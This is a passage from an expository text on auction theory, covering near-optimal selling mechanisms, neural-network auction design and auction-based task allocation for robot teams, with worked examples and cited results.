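Huang's proof compares how much of the buyer's total value $S$ each method fails to collect. The two-buyer auction collects the smaller of two independent totals. A menu leaves some of the value to the buyer as profit and some in unsold items. Let $w$ be the buyer's total value minus profit, so $w$ equals the payment plus the value of the unsold items.

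If a buyer who receives an item values it a little more, the buyer's profit rises by the same amount and $w$ stays the same. So $w$ varies only to the extent that items remain unsold. For regular distributions, this implies that the average value of the unsold items is at least half the average difference between two independent draws of $w$. The average payment is therefore at most the average of the smaller of the two draws. Since $w$ never exceeds $S$, that average is at most what the two-buyer auction earns.

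Without regularity, one extra buyer is not enough. Huang constructed markets in which the number of buyers needed to match the optimal revenue exactly grows with the logarithm of the number of items, even if the seller can choose the better of selling the items separately and bundling them. Earlier work had shown that a fixed number of buyers is enough to reach 99% of it.

### Several bundles and longer menus

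A seller can earn more by pricing several smaller bundles than by pricing every item separately or selling everything as one bundle. Rubinstein (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Simple Mechanisms*, gives an example with four items. Two are each worth 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the other two are each worth 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 1. Separate prices earn 4 on average, and so does a single bundle. Pricing the first pair at 3 and the second at 11 earns 4.34.

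Bundling some items and pricing the rest separately can earn almost twice as much as using either method alone. Suppose half of the items have a predictable total value, and the other half have rare, high values. A seller who bundles the first half and prices the second half separately collects most of the revenue from both. Pricing every item separately would lose most of the revenue from the first half, and selling everything in one bundle would lose most of the revenue from the second.

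Finding the best division into bundles is NP-hard, but Rubinstein shows that a seller can come within any chosen percentage of its revenue in polynomial time. This is possible because a nearly optimal division needs only a fixed number of bundles with more than one item, however many items there are. The remaining items can be sold separately. Buyers find such prices easy to use because they can decide on each bundle without thinking about the others, and they gain nothing by returning under another name.

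More complicated menus price combinations of items individually. In the earlier example with a lottery, the revenue rises with the menu like this:

| Menu | Revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Both items for 3 | 2.25 | 86% |
| First item for 2, or both for 4 | 2.50 | 95% |
| First item and half a chance of the second for 2.50, or both for 4 | 2.63 | 100% |

For a fixed number of items with independent values, a long enough finite menu can earn any share of the optimal revenue below 100%. The proof, in the paper on menu length discussed earlier, covers even values with no upper limit. But the necessary length can be exponential in the number of items, so in practice most of the gain has to come from the first few entries.

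With several buyers, dividing the items into fixed bundles can lose much more revenue. Suppose each of many buyers wants a small, unpredictable selection of the items. The seller has to choose the bundles before knowing who wants what, so most bundles contain little that any one buyer values. Babaioff and colleagues showed that the loss grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Rubinstein describes a better method for this market. The seller approaches the buyers in turn and charges each a fee slightly below the average value of their favourite selection. The buyer then picks as many of the remaining items as that selection contains. This works because the total value of a selection is predictable even though its contents are not.

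### A buyer who wants only one item

Some buyers want only one item out of many, such as a traveller choosing a hotel room. A bundle is worth no more to them than its best item, so the seller has to rely on item prices or lotteries. The best menu may need exponentially many lotteries, even if each item has only two possible values. Finding the best item prices is NP-hard.

A simple method is to set prices at which every item has the same virtual value. Suppose a standard room is worth between 0 and 100 to the traveller, and a suite between 0 and 200, uniformly and independently. At a common virtual value of 20, the prices are 60 and 110, and they earn 60.7 on average. No item prices can earn more than Myerson's auction would earn from two bidders with these values, which was 64.6 in the Red and Blue example. These prices therefore earn at least about 94% of what the best item prices would.

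*Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (Jin and Lu, 2024) proves that prices of this kind always earn at least 1/3 of what the best lotteries could earn. The best previous guarantee, from 2010, was 1/4. The proof treats each item as a separate bidder for a single sale and uses a variant of the prophet inequality.

Each of the two steps in the earlier proof could lose half the revenue, but both losses never occur in the same market. Jin and Lu combine the steps into one. The factor of 3 is exact relative to the upper bound they use in place of the optimum, so any further improvement against lotteries needs a better bound or a different method. The true factor for these prices is between 2 and 3 against lotteries and exactly 2 against the best item prices.

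It is also unclear how much revenue a seller can lose by giving up lotteries. The best item prices earn at least 1/3 of what lotteries could, and in the worst known example they earn 88%.

### Auctions found by neural networks

When nobody can derive the best auction, a computer can search for a good one. In 2019, Paul Dütting, Zhe Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to compute each bidder's payment and chance of getting each item from the bidders' reported values. Training adjusts the network to raise the average payment over a large sample of valuations. It also penalises *regret*, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. A second search estimates regret by looking for each bidder's most profitable misreport.

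They tested the method on two items whose values are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, where the optimal revenue is known to be 0.549. The network earned 0.554, with an average regret below 0.001. An exactly truthful auction cannot earn more than the optimum on average, so the extra revenue must come from the small remaining violations of truthfulness or from chance in the test sample. A regret of 0.001 is about 0.2% of the revenue, and few buyers would bother to lie for so small a gain. The regret is only an estimate, though, because the search for profitable lies may miss a better one.

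Training the network took about nine hours for two bidders and three items. A linear program for the same problem took 69 hours, even though it allowed only five possible values per item, and its solution violated truthfulness more than the network's did. The seller trains the network before the auction, and running it then takes a fraction of a second. A new set of distributions may require retraining.

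Designers can also limit training to auctions that are truthful by construction. For one buyer, the network can learn the entries and prices of a menu, from which the buyer picks the best entry. For several bidders, it can learn the range of a maximal-in-range mechanism, along with fixed bonuses for particular allocations. Poor training then lowers revenue but never gives bidders a reason to lie. However, these formats may exclude the best auction.

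## Auctions as a way to divide tasks among cooperating agents

Much of the complexity in the auctions so far comes from guarding against bidders who might lie. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, point out that strategic behaviour is not a problem when the same party controls both the auction and the bidders' preferences. A company that owns all the robots in its warehouse, for example, can program them to bid honestly. No money has to change hands, and any prices only show which tasks are in demand.

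The company could also collect all the data and compute the allocation centrally. An auction spreads the computation across the robots, with each one calculating its own bids and sending only a few numbers. If a robot finds its path blocked, the robots can auction their remaining tasks again.

### One task per agent

The simplest problem is to give each of $n$ agents one of $n$ tasks so that the total value is as high as possible. Bertsekas, in *Auction Algorithms*, describes a method he first proposed in 1979. All prices can start at zero, and each round works as follows:

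1. Pick an agent that has no task, and subtract each task's price from its value to this agent. The result is the agent's profit from that task.
2. The agent takes the task with the highest profit. If another agent held that task, it now has none.
3. Raise the task's price by the difference between the agent's highest and second-highest profits, plus a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

The auction ends when every agent has a task. For example, suppose three robots have these values for three tasks:

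| | Task *a* | Task *b* | Task *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Blue | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Green | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Choosing the most valuable remaining pair each time would give *a* to Red, *b* to Green and *c* to Blue, for a total of 19. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the auction does better:

| Round | Bidder | Profits from *a*, *b* and *c* | Result | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 10, 8, 3 | Takes *a* | 2.3 |
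| 2 | Blue | 6.7, 3, 2 | Takes *a* from Red | 6.3 |
| 3 | Red | 3.7, 8, 3 | Takes *b* | 4.6 |
| 4 | Green | −2.3, 2.4, 5 | Takes *c* | 2.9 |

The total is 22, which is optimal. Blue has no good alternative to *a*, so it bids up the price until Red switches to *b*.

### Why the result is within nε of the optimum

Just after a bid, the agent's profit from its new task is exactly $\varepsilon$ below the profit it would get from the second-best task. The price of its task stays the same while the agent holds it, and the other prices can only rise, so every agent ends within $\varepsilon$ of its highest possible profit.

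Write $a_{ij}$ for the value of task $j$ to agent $i$, $p_j$ for the final price, and $j_i$ for the task that agent $i$ gets. In any other complete assignment, agent $i$ gets some task $k_i$, and

$$a_{ik_i}-p_{k_i}\;\le\;a_{ij_i}-p_{j_i}+\varepsilon .$$

Now add this up over all agents. Both assignments use every task exactly once, so the prices cancel out:

$$\sum_i a_{ik_i}\;\le\;\sum_i a_{ij_i}+n\varepsilon .$$

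The total value of any other assignment can therefore exceed the auction's by at most $n\varepsilon$. If all the values are whole numbers, the totals are too. When $\varepsilon$ is below $1/n$, the loss is less than 1, so it must be zero and the auction's assignment is optimal. With three robots, for example, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is small enough.

The auction always ends if every agent can do every task. Once a task has received a bid, it always has a holder, so the auction ends when every task has received a bid. Until then, each bid raises the price of some task by at least $\varepsilon$, so the contested tasks eventually become so expensive that an agent prefers a task nobody has bid for.

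### Accuracy against rounds

A larger $\varepsilon$ can end the auction sooner but with a worse result. When $\varepsilon$ is 5, Red's first bid raises the price of *a* to 7. Blue then settles for *b* and Green takes *c*. The auction ends after three rounds with a total of 18.

The number of rounds matters more when several agents compete for equally good tasks. Suppose *a* and *b* are each worth 100 to all three robots, and *c* is worth nothing. Without $\varepsilon$, a robot's best and second-best profits are equal, so its bid leaves the price unchanged, and the robots would take the same two tasks from each other forever. With $\varepsilon$, they raise the two prices in small steps until *c* is just as profitable. Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, calls this a *price war* and shows that it takes about $C/\varepsilon$ rounds in this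 example, where $C$ is the value of the contested tasks. That is about 330 rounds when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and about 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 5.

The usual remedy is *ε-scaling*, in which the auctioneer first runs the auction with a large $\varepsilon$ to get rough prices quickly, then starts from those prices and runs it again with a smaller $\varepsilon$. Bertsekas (2025), in *Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem*, suggests dividing $\varepsilon$ by 4 to 10 each time. With scaling, the worst-case running time grows only with the logarithm of the values, whereas without it, multiplying all the values by ten can mean ten times as many rounds.

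Old prices are also a good starting point when the values change slightly, so the method suits problems that recur with small variations. It still works if agents bid simultaneously or use outdated prices. Bertsekas reports that it typically far outperforms competing methods, though he acknowledges that assessments differ for one widely used program.

### Tasks that affect each other's cost

Bertsekas's method gives each agent one task, so combinations of tasks don't arise. They matter when a robot visits several places, because a second target adds little travel if it is near the first and a lot if it is in the opposite direction. Koenig and colleagues compare three auctions for a team of robots that has to visit a set of targets with the least total travel. The robots don't have to return to where they started.

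In a combinatorial auction, each robot bids the length of its shortest route for every possible bundle of targets, and the auctioneer picks the combination with the shortest total length. This finds the optimum, but the number of bids and the choice of winners cause the same difficulties as in VCG, and each bid also requires solving an NP-hard routing problem.

At the other extreme, each robot bids on every target as if that target were the only one, and all the targets go to their lowest bidders at once. This is quick but can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose 10 targets lie in a row, 1 metre apart, and each has its own robot 100 metres away. Each robot goes to its own target, for a total of 1,000 metres, although the robot at either end of the row could visit all 10 targets in 109 metres.

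A *sequential single-item auction* allocates one target per round. Each robot bids the distance that a target would add to its route, given the targets it has already won. The lowest bid wins, and the robots bid again on the remaining targets. In the example, the robot that wins the first target bids only about 1 metre for the one next to it, while the others bid about 100. The same advantage repeats for each target along the row, so that robot visits them all.

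### The factor of 2

Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, analysed auctions of this kind, and Koenig and colleagues outline the proof that the sequential auction's total travel is at most twice the minimum:

1. In any round, consider all the robots' starting points and all the targets already won. Let $d$ be the shortest distance from any of these places to a remaining target.
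2. The robot whose route includes that place could make a detour to the target and back, adding at most $2d$. The winning bid is therefore at most $2d$.
3. Now consider the cheapest network of links that connects every target to some robot. The distances $d$ from all the rounds add up to at most the length of this network.
4. The optimal routes also connect every target to a robot, so they are at least as long as the network. The auction's routes are therefore at most twice as long as the optimal ones.

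The proof requires that the distance between two points is the same for every robot and in both directions, that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and that the robots know the terrain. It applies only to minimizing total travel distance, and Koenig and colleagues found no constant-factor guarantee for the other team goals they studied. The guarantee still holds if each robot, instead of finding its shortest route, keeps its current one and inserts each new target where it adds the least distance. The auction then runs in polynomial time.

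The worst-case loss is at least 50%. Suppose Red, target *a*, Blue and target *b* lie along a line in that order, 1 metre apart. The best plan sends Red to *a* and Blue to *b*, for a total of 2 metres. But Blue is as close to *a* as Red is, so it may win *a* first. Going on from *a* to *b* would then add 2 metres to Blue's route, while Red would have to travel 3 metres to reach *b*, so Blue wins *b* too and travels 3 metres in total.

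*Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) also proves a factor-of-2 bound for a version that computes the routes only after the auction, and gives a method for checking how sensitive the allocation is to changes in the costs.

### Agreement without an auctioneer

In a sequential auction, every robot has to hear every bid. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed a method for vehicles that can only communicate with their neighbours. Their *consensus-based bundle algorithm* (CBBA) alternates between two phases:

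1. **Building a bundle.** Each robot adds tasks to its own list one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most value among those where it can beat the highest bid it knows of. Its bid is that added value.
2. **Reaching agreement.** Neighbours exchange their records of the highest bids and who made them. A robot that finds it has been outbid drops the task, along with every task it added later, because those bids assumed that it would also do the dropped task.

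The robots repeat this until they all agree. If the valuations are submodular, meaning that a task never adds more value to a longer list than to a shorter one, the result is the same as if a central auctioneer had repeatedly picked the robot and task with the highest added value. The total value is then at least 50% of the optimum, provided extra tasks never lower a robot's value.

To see why, let $g_j$ be the value that task $j$ added when the auctioneer assigned it. Let $G_i$ be the tasks that robot $i$ gets, and $O_i$ the tasks it would get in the optimum. Then

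$$v_i(O_i)\;\le\;v_i(G_i)+\sum_{j\in O_i} g_j .$$

If robot $i$ received the tasks in $O_i$ on top of its own, each task $j$ would add no more value than it would have added to robot $i$ when the auctioneer assigned $j$. That value is at most $g_j$, because the auctioneer chose the highest added value available. Summed over all robots, the first terms on the right equal the value of the greedy allocation, and so do the second terms. The optimum is therefore at most twice the greedy value.

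The loss can be almost this large. Suppose Red can do only one task, either *a* with a value of 10.1 or *b* with a value of 10, and Blue can do only *a*, with a value of 10. Red takes *a* and nobody does *b*, so the team achieves 10.1 instead of 20.

Later methods have better guarantees. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) cites a decentralised algorithm that guarantees 63% under the same conditions, and 37% if extra tasks can lower the value.

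These guarantees assume that a task's value to a robot does not depend on what the other robots do. Suppose two drones can each map an area worth 10, but the areas overlap and are worth only 12 together. If both bid 10 at once, their bids overstate the combined value by 8. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025), accepting several such bids together can lower the team's total value and prevent the method from converging. Its method accepts only the team's highest bid each time, so that every later bid takes the accepted ones into account.

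### Simulated robot teams

The 50% guarantee applies to total value and implies little about total travel, which many teams want to minimise. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) tested CBBA on this goal in 4,000 random simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots and two to four tasks per robot. They used an exact solver to find the shortest possible total distance in each world.

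CBBA's median result was 81% to 84% of the optimum, depending on team size, so its routes were typically about 19% to 23% longer than optimal. Rodriguez and colleagues' own method reached about 97%. It first links neighbouring tasks into chains. A robot can then claim all or part of a chain, and can take tasks from another robot. The method's median number of rounds was about one lower than CBBA's.

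In a further 3,280 worlds with 10 to 50 tasks, the new method averaged above roughly 90% of the optimum for every combination of team size and number of tasks. It did worst when there were many tasks per robot. Every robot could communicate with every other in all the simulations, so they did not test the situation CBBA was designed for. The simulations also left out the sequential auction, which has a proven bound for total travel. Rodriguez and colleagues counted rounds and did not measure time in seconds.

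Li, Bakshi and colleagues (2026) timed a sequential auction in *Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets*. Their simulated factory robots collect and deliver loads, and each robot bids the energy it would need to do a task after those it has already won. The factor of 2 does not apply here because the energy needed to go from one delivery to the next depends on the direction.

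They ran 505 simulations with 2 to 20 robots and up to 100 tasks. In the small cases, with at most three robots and eight tasks, they could compare the auction with every possible assignment. It used 2.1% more energy than the best one on average and 4.5% more in the worst case. The true loss may be larger, because the comparison did not try different orders of doing the tasks. With 10 robots, an ordinary processor took:

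| Tasks | Auction | Planning the robots' movements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 ms | 48 ms |
| 20 | 6.3 ms | 125 ms |
| 50 | 43 ms | 387 ms |
| 100 | 405 ms | 1,242 ms |

The loss was not measured for the larger cases, because 10 robots and 100 tasks allow $10^{100}$ assignments, too many to check. The auction used 25% less energy than a rule that sends robots to the nearest task when there were 20 robots, but 3% more when there were two.

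A simpler bid often worked better. On a uniform floor, robots that bid distance used about 3.5% less energy than robots that bid estimated energy. Energy use on such a floor is almost proportional to distance, and the energy estimates were off by 16% on average, enough to make the auction pick the wrong winner in 13% of rounds. Energy bids did better only when friction varied more than tenfold across the floor, and then by a little over 2%.

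Robots that have to reach agreement among themselves can spend longer communicating than computing. In simulations from *Threshold Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Operations* (2019), CBBA needed 46% as many rounds of communication as a decentralised sequential greedy method when there were 10 drones, but 87% as many when there were 50. With 50 drones, a variant in which drones accept any task that adds enough value, instead of looking for the best one, needed 14% of the rounds and 1.2% of the running time.

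### When the agents have different owners

All of these methods are open to manipulation if the robots belong to competing companies. Suppose the owners in the three-robot example have to pay the final prices. Blue values *a* at 9 and pays 6.3 for it if its owner reports that value truthfully. If the owner claims a value of 7, the bidding stops sooner and Blue gets *a* for 4.3. But if the owner claims only 5, Red gets *a*, and the total value falls from 22 to 19.

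This case is easy to fix because the auction can find the exact optimum quickly when each agent gets one task. The auctioneer can then ignore the final prices and charge VCG payments. If Blue won *a*, it would pay 4 whatever its owner had bid. Bertsekas designed the method for fast computation, not for such cases, though he notes that in a real auction the agent left with a worthless task might need compensation.

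Truthful bidding is harder to achieve in routing. If the companies receive nothing for doing the work, each will exaggerate its costs to avoid it. Paying them does not make the sequential auction truthful either. Li and colleagues point out that their auction is monotone, meaning that a winner who lowers its bid still wins. Combined with critical payments, monotonicity would make the auction truthful if each robot could do only one task, but here a robot can win several, and winning one changes the cost of the next.

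Suppose Red is at 0 on a line, Blue is at 12, and there are targets at 6 and 7. In each round, the winner is paid the most it could have asked and still won. If both honestly bid the extra distance they would have to travel, Blue wins the target at 7 and then the one at 6, travelling 6 in total, and Red earns nothing. But Red can bid 4 for the target at 6, even though it is 6 away. Red wins and is paid 5, because Blue's lowest bid is 5, for the target at 7. That target is now 1 away from Red's route, so Red wins it too and is again paid 5. Red is paid 10 for travelling 7, a profit of 3, and the total distance rises from 6 to 7.

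VCG payments would remove the reason to lie if the auctioneer could find the optimal routes, but they do not work with a greedy method like the sequential auction. In CBBA, the robots also pass on each other's bids, so a dishonest owner could misreport its rivals' bids as well as its own.
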